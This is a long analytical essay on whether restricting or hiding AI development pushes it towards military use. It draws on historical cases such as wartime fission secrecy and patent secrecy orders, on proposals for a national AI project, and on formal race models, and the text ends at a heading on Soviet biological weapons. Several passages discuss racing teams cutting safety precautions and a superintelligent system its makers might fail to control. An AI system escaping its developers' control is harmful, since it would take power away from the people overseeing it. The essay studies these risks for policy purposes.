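# Whether restriction and secrecy make AI development more military

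## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Much research on artificial intelligence is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military uses. A program that picks out tumours in medical scans works in much the same way as one that picks out vehicles in drone video, and a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them to break in. Governments, funders, employees and campaigners who dislike where AI is heading can try to hold the work back by banning it, requiring licences, attaching conditions to grants, shaming the people who do it, or imposing export controls. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In this report, "restriction" means any such outside limit.

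A common objection to restricting AI development is that the work continues in secret and ends up with armed forces and intelligence services. The opposite view is that open research arms everyone, including armies, and that restricting it reduces the military danger. No covert AI project has come to light under a ban on such work, so the evidence for either view comes from older technologies and milder restrictions.

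Militarisation, secrecy and displacement are easily confused in this dispute. Militarisation is a shift of research, money, people or finished systems towards use in weapons, targeting, military intelligence or offensive cyber operations. In closed development, outsiders know that the work exists but little more, as when a company announces a new model but keeps its methods to itself. A covert project is one whose existence its owners hide, usually because it breaks a rule or an agreement. Secrecy is separate from militarisation, since closed work can be wholly civil and much military work is public, including its contracts and prices. Displacement occurs when restricted work moves to another country, company, sponsor or secret site instead of ending, and displaced work may also stay civil. Evidence that a project moved or became secret therefore does not show that it became military.

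### Who has made the claim

The dispute is older than today's AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He feared that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) and robotics might each produce things that copy themselves and spread. He called for "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of research too dangerous to pursue, and cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent. He also saw that relinquishment would be hard to verify. The new fields did not split into commercial and military parts as nuclear work had done fairly cleanly in 1945, so inspectors would have to look inside a great deal of ordinary business.

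The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000), accepting most of Joy's fears but rejecting his remedy. He argued that nanotechnology grows out of a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry, and that many separate projects pursue it for different ends, so there is no single effort to stop. If people tried to abandon the whole field, he warned, the work would go underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". He had already made the point more briefly in a letter to *Wired*, which a mailing-list post, *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), reproduces, and he repeated it to a committee of the US Congress in 2003, in the *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*.

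Kurzweil supported some restrictions, though people who repeat his argument tend to forget this. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would agree not to build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He and Joy disagreed about how broad relinquishment should be. A narrow ban that held would therefore not be evidence against Kurzweil's argument.

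His version hardly mentions armies. The futurist Jamais Cascio, who had debated Joy in 2000, brought the military into the argument. In *Open the Future* (2004), he argued that attempts to control powerful technologies have repeatedly driven them into the hands of "secretive government agencies", political movements and global corporations, which then act without public oversight. His examples were the National Security Agency (the American signals-intelligence service), the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the seed company Monsanto and secret weapons laboratories that defied treaties. He did not show that controls had caused any of these cases. A laboratory that breaks a treaty may be older than the treaty, and might have been larger without it. In another answer to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More supplied a motive, which is that these technologies promise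 offensive and defensive military capabilities. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, and More saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that are harder to detect.

In 2023 the argument was applied to AI itself. An open letter that spring asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. Later that year the AI researcher Nora Belrose contributed an essay, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", to a written debate on the idea. The blogger Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, reproduces her list of likely consequences. Illegal laboratories would form inside the countries that paused and train their models on hardware abroad to escape detection. The least careful researchers would go to work for laboratories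 in other countries, often remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment and get ahead. Belrose doubted that a pause could be global, because each country stood to gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. She expected some of these forecasts to prove wrong.

Opponents of newer proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have revived the argument. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports their view that a ban would push research underground or towards less trustworthy states. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, argues more broadly that nations which restrict inquiry fall behind, and favours audits and incident monitoring over a ban.

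The strongest form of the claim is that restrictions would bind civil laboratories but not the military. Civil laboratories publish, raise money openly and answer to courts. A defence ministry has its own budget, its own secrecy laws and a reason to continue. If civil laboratories hold the technical lead and a pause binds only them, the lead will pass after some years to people who work for the military. Military AI would then grow where the people who might have restrained it could no longer see it, and any later agreement would have to cover secret weapons research, which is about the hardest thing to inspect.

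### The reply from isolation

Some people who want AI research to stop answer that they would be glad to see it go underground, because they expect it to move more slowly there. At present thousands of researchers read one another's papers, change jobs and build on one another's results. Suppose that each discovery depends on the one before it. If a group keeps a discovery secret, no other group can take the next step until it has made the same discovery itself. Ten hidden teams may each have to repeat work that they could all have learned from one paper. If these teams also cannot recruit freely, sell services or take investors' money, they will advance slowly even if there are many of them.

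The reply is strong against Belrose's illegal laboratories and Kurzweil's terrorists, who would have few staff, no lawful customers and a constant fear of discovery. It is weaker against a state, which can fund research without sales, recruit without advertising, and let several secret teams with security clearances read one another's work. The reply also depends on the restriction reaching nearly everybody. If one large country stays outside, its researchers will keep publishing and hidden teams elsewhere will keep reading their work. Someone can also believe that an underground field would be less dangerous and still think it very unlikely that anyone could bring one about.

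### How restriction could make AI more military

Restriction and secrecy might make AI development more military by five routes. People often combine these routes in argument, but testing each one requires different evidence.

Restriction may move AI work to places with looser rules. Prakash (2023) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause because it would benefit China. Kurzweil did not sign the letter either, and *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023) gives as one of his reasons that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. Relocated staff, new laboratories and chips bought elsewhere would be evidence of such a move. The move is displacement, and it becomes militarisation only if the new host country's armed forces have more control over the work than the old one's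 had, which must be shown separately.

Military sponsors may replace civil ones. A laboratory that loses a grant or a customer still has salaries to pay, and a defence ministry may be the only large buyer left. Whoever pays then influences the choice of problems and perhaps decides who may read the results. The shift is easiest where the rule exempts the armed forces. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, a conservative outlet's attack on a US senator's proposal, raises the possibility that Beijing would exempt military research from a pause. The piece is partisan and the possibility is speculative, but in any country a pause that exempts military research raises the military share of the field.

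Restriction could also make AI development more military without anyone changing sponsor, if the people with weaker military motives simply stop. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* records the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle making this argument against Joy. He said that trying to block a technology only ensures that the most responsible parties do not develop it, and that a relinquishment that is less than completely effective is not effective at all. The first claim is plausible, because people with a strong military motive will put up with more risk and inconvenience than people who want to sell a chatbot. The second fits a device that copies itself, where one success anywhere is enough, better than it fits military advantage, which comes in degrees. *Pause For Thought* recounts that David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, pointed out that arms treaties had left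 the world with fewer nuclear powers than it would otherwise have had, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. He also came to think that a full moratorium on AI would be harder to get than he had supposed. In his own letter to *Wired*, the novelist Vernor Vinge distrusted any relinquishment whose enforcement would need the relinquished technology. In such a case the enforcers, who are usually states, would be among those who carry on with it.

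Secrecy may prevent outsiders from objecting, since employees can protest against a contract, journalists can report it and legislators can question it only if they know it exists. Cascio gave this concern the most weight. He thought the public loses when the process is secret and the aim is power. The concern applies fully to covert projects but only partly to closed development, where outsiders at least know whom to ask. Some restrictions can also reveal more, since a licence rule that comes with inspections may let officials see more than they could before.

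The last way restriction and secrecy could make AI development more military is through other countries' reactions. When a rival's researchers stop publishing, a government cannot tell whether they have stopped working or have started on weapons, and a cautious general will plan for weapons. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, would settle the matter. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, a commentary on proposals for an AI pause, doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without confirmation that Beijing was honouring it, and describes militaries as afraid of surprise. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) adds that states would not be eager to open their most advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. If suspicion does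 lead to new military projects, they will appear in the country that was watching, so a count limited to the restricted country will miss them.

### How restriction could make AI less military

Armies draw on the same chips, people and papers as everybody else, and a restriction may reduce all of these.

Compute, the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models, is the input that advocates of a halt mention most. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book in favour of such a halt, notes that a leading model now takes an extraordinary number of these chips and huge amounts of electricity. Both are hard to hide, and a covert project would need them as much as a lawful one. This argument weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing and hardware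 keeps improving. In the long run, as *Pause For Thought* argues, regulators would have to restrict ever more ordinary machines. A government short of compute may also supply its armed forces first, leaving civilian users to bear most of the cut.

People are the second input. If a field offers no legal careers, fewer students will enter it and fewer teachers will be there to train them. Many of those already in it would rather change fields than work at a secret site. An army that wants AI specialists would then have fewer people to recruit. Belrose's prediction of a brain drain is a reason to doubt this, at least for the early years, when the trained people already exist and are looking for work.

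Armies can copy only what others have made available. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, credits a single 2017 paper with starting the boom in large language models, and concludes that research into more powerful and more efficient methods should stop along with the training of large models. A defence laboratory could read that paper as easily as a start-up could. It can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Under restricted release, a developer gives only selected users access to a model or to its most dangerous functions, which leaves armies less to copy.

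Cascio drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He granted that terrorists and dictators would use published knowledge to make weapons, but he thought they would get it anyway, and that publication also gives millions of other people the means to find faults and build defences. The two sides can agree that armies read published research and still disagree about how much armies would learn without it and whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

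### Share and amount

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two quantities. The military share is the fraction of AI work that is military, and the military amount is the total quantity of military AI work. A restriction can raise the share while lowering the amount, but people who report a rise in the share often write as if they had shown a rise in the amount.

Let m0 be the fraction of projects that is military before a restriction. Afterwards a fraction s of the original number of projects continues, and a fraction m1 of those is military. If there were N projects to begin with, the number of military projects goes from m0 × N to s × m1 × N. N cancels, so the amount rises only if

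s × m1 > m0.

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 projects are military before the restriction, and half of the surviving projects are military after it.

| | All projects | Military projects | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After, if 30 continue | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| After, if 20 continue | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| After, if 10 continue | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The military share rises fivefold in all three outcomes, but the amount of military work rises by half in one, stays level in another and falls by half in the last. The amount stays level when s, the fraction of projects that continue, equals m0 divided by m1, which here is one in five. If fewer than one in ten projects continue, the amount falls even if all of them are military.

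Where 30 projects survive and 15 are military, at least five of those 15 must be new to military work, because only ten projects were military at the start. Merkle's selection of the irresponsible cannot produce these new military projects. If civil projects close and military ones stay open, the military share rises but the amount of military work does not change. For the amount to rise, someone must take up military work who was not doing it before: a civil laboratory with a new sponsor, a company whose critics have gone quiet, a displaced team whose new government wants weapons, or a frightened rival. Anyone who claims that a restriction will increase military AI should be able to say which of these will happen.

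The sum counts every project equally, so a military programme training a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) counts no more than a two-person study of supply schedules. Five well-funded projects might matter more than fifteen poorly funded ones. The inequality still holds if money or compute replaces the number of projects, but neither measures what the finished systems can do. Outsiders' counts also miss covert projects, so any known total is a minimum.

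The comparison also has to account for growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the restriction the 100 projects would have grown to 200, still one-tenth military, for a total of 20 military projects. If there are 15 under the restriction, that is more than the original 10 but fewer than there would have been otherwise. The right comparison is with what would have happened without the restriction. No one can observe that, and people's estimates of it tend to favor the side they already sympathize with.

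### Questions for each case

Four questions make the historical and present-day cases comparable.

- What did someone restrict, and how broadly? A ban on a whole field, a condition on one agency's grants and a company's refusal of one kind of contract put very different pressure on the people concerned. It matters too whether the rule exempted military work.
- Where did the work go? It may have ended, moved abroad, found a new sponsor or gone into hiding. The best evidence is about particular people, budgets and machines, and a general impression that a field "went dark" is worth little.
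- What happened to the military share, and what happened to the military amount? In many cases the records will support an answer about only one of them.
- What else could explain the outcome? A war, a hostile neighbour or a technology that had just become useful to soldiers can militarise a field with no restriction at all. Cascio himself thought that competition for power was the driving force, and that no nation would risk falling behind whatever the treaties required. If he was right about that, states would have pursued military AI in any event, and the restriction he blamed may have had little to do with it.

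## Secret fission research, and proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In early 1939, university physicists openly published their work on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. By the end of 1942, the US Army's Manhattan Project was using that work to build a bomb, and journals published almost nothing new on the subject. Fission research had gone from civilian and open to military and secret in under four years. This history can therefore serve as a warning against secrecy in AI, though some advocates of a secure national AI project treat it as a model.

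The earliest restriction came from the physicists themselves, and it applied only to publication. Nobody had to stop an experiment.

### How the physicists stopped publishing

The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs the episode from private papers and interviews. It began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. From 1933 he looked for an element that would release two particles when one struck it, so that each reaction could set off more. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and the mechanisms he had in mind at the time would indeed not have worked. They also suspected he wanted money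 from the patent, and they disliked secrecy in science on principle.

In January 1939 Szilard, then in New York, learned that uranium atoms could be split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one neutron, but nobody yet knew whether it did. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely, and when Szilard suggested keeping the work secret he answered "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a bomb might be possible and said he would cable if the Americans decided to hold back their papers. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in March his group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

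The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal to delay printing. Szilard's friends approached the other laboratories with a plan. Authors would still send papers to the journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them and the cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that the plan could work.

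Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and the plan seemed to him to come only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others broke the pact, his team would lose the credit for its discoveries and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American press release had persuaded the French that the main result was already public. The US government's account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives only one reason, that the *Physical Review* had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. It also lists Fermi among those who promoted secrecy. Weart had the cables and the participants' recollections, so his version is more reliable.

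On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

When war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold fission papers, while Americans mostly kept publishing. A government committee on uranium existed by then, but it left censorship to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own long paper on reactor design. He also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself be split. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb.

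In June 1940 the *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step of that route. The researchers had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just begun writing to journal editors with a plan. Editors would send him papers on fission, his committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers, and the journals would eventually publish them with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

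### Graphite and the missing papers

The silence slowed one rival and alerted another.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious candidate, but it would work only if it absorbed almost none. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured its absorption and found it extremely small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the administrator who oversaw the group, then took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the value to himself. Later that year German physicists measured it themselves and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

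Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is uncertain, because the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle soon pointed out that impurities could spoil such a measurement, and according to some later accounts the German army stayed with heavy water partly because very pure graphite looked too expensive. But withholding the number does seem to have handicapped everyone who lacked it. British researchers followed the French in preferring heavy water, and Soviet researchers did not at first take carbon seriously either. This is good evidence that research slows down when researchers cannot read one another's work, and that secrecy can hinder allies as well as the enemy.

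The same lack of publications led Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, to infer that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response and hardly anything else on fission. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in the first year after it became known, so they were unlikely to have suddenly lost interest. Flerov wrote to Soviet officials and, in April 1942, to Stalin, urging them to start their own bomb project.

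The Soviet government was also warned by its spies, who had obtained British documents on a uranium bomb in 1941. The programme it began in the autumn of 1942 was small. How much Flerov's letter contributed to that decision is uncertain, but his reasoning was correct.

Secrecy is easier to notice when more research disappears. A reader in Berlin could not have noticed the one number Fermi withheld, but Breit's committee took a whole subject out of the journals, which anyone with a library could notice. Similarly, an AI laboratory gives little away if it withholds one training method but otherwise publishes as usual. If the best-known researchers in a country all stopped publishing in the same year, foreign governments would draw the same conclusion Flerov did.

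### Whether secrecy made fission military

In Britain and Germany, military interest in fission came before secrecy, which counts against the view that secrecy turned fission into a weapons project. The French paper of April 1939, published in full, led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government, two German physicists to write to the War Office, and a third to write to the education ministry. Weart thinks it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. In the United States, Szilard and Albert Einstein had persuaded the government to form a committee before journals stopped publishing fission research. The early history of fission is therefore better evidence that openness arms everyone than that secrecy does.

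War accounts for most of what followed. It gave governments a reason to pay for a bomb and scientists a reason to hide their results, and Lawrence's change of mind shows how directly it led scientists to secrecy. After September 1939, researchers in the warring countries withheld anything with even a remote military use, not just fission results. The American army would very likely have taken an interest in the bomb in 1942 even if the *Physical Review* had still been printing papers about it.

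Secrecy probably made fission research somewhat more military by causing fear. The Allies did not know how far the Germans had got, and many Allied scientists assumed the worst. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall Einstein's remark, printed in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. German secrecy thus helped to justify American work on the bomb. The lack of American publications also alarmed Flerov. But these countries were at war or close to it, and their scientists already expected one another to look for weapons. In peacetime, the same gap in the journals would have been weaker evidence of weapons research.

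Military fission research grew enormously, both in amount and as a share of all fission research. The restriction explains little of either increase, because it never forced anyone out of civil research and into the army.

### Patents under wartime secrecy orders

Fission is a single case, and the war affected every part of it. Secrecy orders on American patent applications provide thousands of smaller cases that are easier to compare. In July 1940 Congress allowed the patent office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret, and to withhold their patents, for as long as disclosure might harm national defence. Applicants could offer their inventions to the government but could not appeal, and after 1941 they could go to prison for disclosing them. Officials issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the war, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Nearly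 all the orders still in force lapsed on 30 November 1945.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used the common end date in 1945 to measure the effects of secrecy. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents from each year with open patents of the same year and technical class, then tested whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy shortened. He used this method because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have distorted a simple comparison of secret and open patents. As a check, he also looked at applications that officials had examined for secrecy but left open. His records cover 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the likely total. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after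 1945, so his results do not apply to the bomb project.

Patents kept secret longer led to less follow-on invention, which Gross measured by citations in later patents. Among inventors without a wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. He found no such pattern among government contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, or among patents that officials had examined and left open. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded. Other inventors lost some years of work that they might have built on these patents, but the ideas were not permanently lost.

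Companies that had received secrecy orders on a large fraction of their wartime patent applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and companies without a government contract accounted for most of the effect.

Gross had to rely on one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont, to measure civilian use. He searched five editions of its product catalogue for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never examined for secrecy appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. Secrecy seems to have kept these products from civilian customers for a few years. It also did what officials wanted,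 since words from the titles of secret patents stayed rare in other patents and in books until 1945 and then spread quickly.

Gross's results bear on militarisation, though he did not set out to measure it. Contractors went on much as before, while companies with only civilian customers withdrew. That would raise the military share of a field without adding any military work. The fields these companies left, such as radar and cryptography, were also useful to armies, so the amount of military work may even have fallen slightly. However, patent counts cannot fully distinguish companies that stopped inventing from those that stopped applying for patents. In August 1945 officials worried that a peacetime version of the rule would drive inventions into the files of private companies, which would make development more closed but not more military.

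The patent office still has this power. In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) expected it to matter little for AI, because it covers only patent applications and AI researchers post their results online almost at once. They thought few researchers would submit papers to a voluntary screening body like Breit's unless the dangers became much more immediate. American law also treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists. They wrote that a similar rule for AI would meet strong opposition and that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. They made an exception for a national-security crisis, and the wartime measures had all been introduced during one.

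### Proposals for a national AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve so fast that the country with the best of them gains a decisive military advantage. He thinks American companies cannot protect their methods from Chinese spies. He predicts that the US government will bring the leading laboratories into a secured national project by 2027 or 2028, and he wants this to happen. He uses the story of Szilard and the graphite measurement to argue for locking laboratories down before it is too late.

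In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across intellectual work. The Commission wanted long contracts to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon rating that would put their orders for supplies ahead of others. Despite the name, such a programme could be quite public. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

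In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, and in the order he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission connects the department's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data so that researchers can train and use AI in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and national security is among the mission's aims, so some results will probably have military uses. But the mission is a public programme for applying AI to science, with private companies as partners, and its stated purpose is not to build superintelligence in secret.

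The name of the newer "Super Intelligence Force" suggests more than is yet known about it. Gizmodo reported in October 2026 that Trump had named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. His appointment brings AI policy closer to the security services, but it does not show that the government has its own laboratory, with researchers and chips, or is about to build one.

These proposals and programmes would bring AI closer to the state while leaving civil laboratories free to work. If they make AI more military, the cause will be government money and a government decision, so critics of restriction cannot count them as evidence. The advocates discuss restriction only as the alternative to their plans. They believe an agreement to hold back would bind the United States while a rival kept working in secret.

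### The objection from the advocates' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of advocates of a race to superintelligence but argue that racing would still be a mistake. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could copy the results if they were able to spy on it, and the United States would lose its lead. Otherwise, they might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. If the project avoided both dangers, it would produce a system stronger than any army, which its makers might not be able to control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke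 and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that, especially if the system had been developed hurriedly and in secret, with no say for the public.

Later work has developed parts of this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

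The advocates reply that rivals will build superintelligence in secret anyway. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is fanciful, because when a lead of a few months could decide everything, any signatory would be tempted to break it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

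Suppose one government thinks the other is holding back with probability p. Using these numbers, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%, so the agreement would make sense even if inspectors missed a great deal.

This result depends on valuing racing alone at 2, however. Someone who believes that the United States could control superintelligence and use it well would set that value much higher. At 9, the other side's restraint has to be more likely than not for restraint to be the better choice. At 10 or more, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough. The advocates and their critics disagree mainly about how likely a winner is to regret having won, which game theory cannot settle. Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state might race. In their example,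 the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement helps by lowering the chance that China will build one.

Both arguments depend partly on whether a rival could hide such a project. Katzke and Futerman, like the advocates of a halt, think its data centres and electricity use would reveal it, and they add that its supply chains and the movements of researchers would too. They allow that this could change if developers learned to train large models across many sites. At present, their reply is stronger against a project that must start from nothing than against one that could grow inside a large, lawful industry. They do not claim that states could control military AI in general, because its civil and military forms are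 too hard to tell apart.

Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A president who launches a missile does the harm directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model to the public and the harm comes later, from people who misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of that release. She does find the analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Public release also creates a problem for anyone planning a secret AI project. No company was selling fission in 1942, so secrecy took no products away from customers. A government that tried to make AI development secret would have to withdraw products that people already use or leave a large open industry running outside the project.

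### What the race models measure

Formal models of a technology race seem to offer a more exact answer about secrecy. Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Because precautions take time, a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

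Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

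s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, stronger teams take fewer risks, and s = x/(e × n − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

When every capability is public, the leader's level of safety depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The leader raises its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, because any more safety would make it worthwhile for the second team to try to overtake. A leader with a close rival therefore takes hardly any precautions.

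For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both races, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning about rivals raises the risk in the high-enmity race and lowers it in the other. Armstrong and colleagues called the general pattern a curse of too much information, but they also warned that secrecy can prevent the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

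The result depends on the older model's assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager removed that assumption. In their two-state model, luck also matters, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on the decisiveness of the race, m. A state with a lead of half a point wins about 62% of the time if m is 1 and over 99% of the time if m is 10. A low m suits a new technology whose path of development is unknown, and a high m an improvement to existing technology.

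Public information then leads states to compete less if they find themselves far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they find themselves close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the harm outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The warning against information therefore applies to fewer races than the 2013 paper suggested, and whether it applies to AI depends on how often a small lead will prove decisive. Countries can also trade openness. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

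All of these results concern accidents or other shared risks of a new technology. In the 2013 model, a disaster happens when developers fail to make their AI safe, whether they work for a company or the military. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume from the start that the prize is a military technology, so their model cannot show that secrecy makes a technology military. The chance of disaster could be low whatever the military's share of development, even in a race between two armies.

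## Two programmes that continued in secret: Soviet biological weapons and Iraqi nuclear work

In 2000 Bill Joy cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent for abandoning dangerous research. Jamais Cascio later pointed to secret laboratories that defied treaties. The history of biological weapons provides evidence for both. From 1969 the United States closed its programme while the Soviet Union prepared a much larger one, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty against such weapons. War explains most of the history of fission, but it cannot explain this outcome, because the two countries were not at war with each other. Iraq's nuclear programme is a test of harsher restriction, because Israel tried to stop it with an air strike.

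### A ban without inspectors

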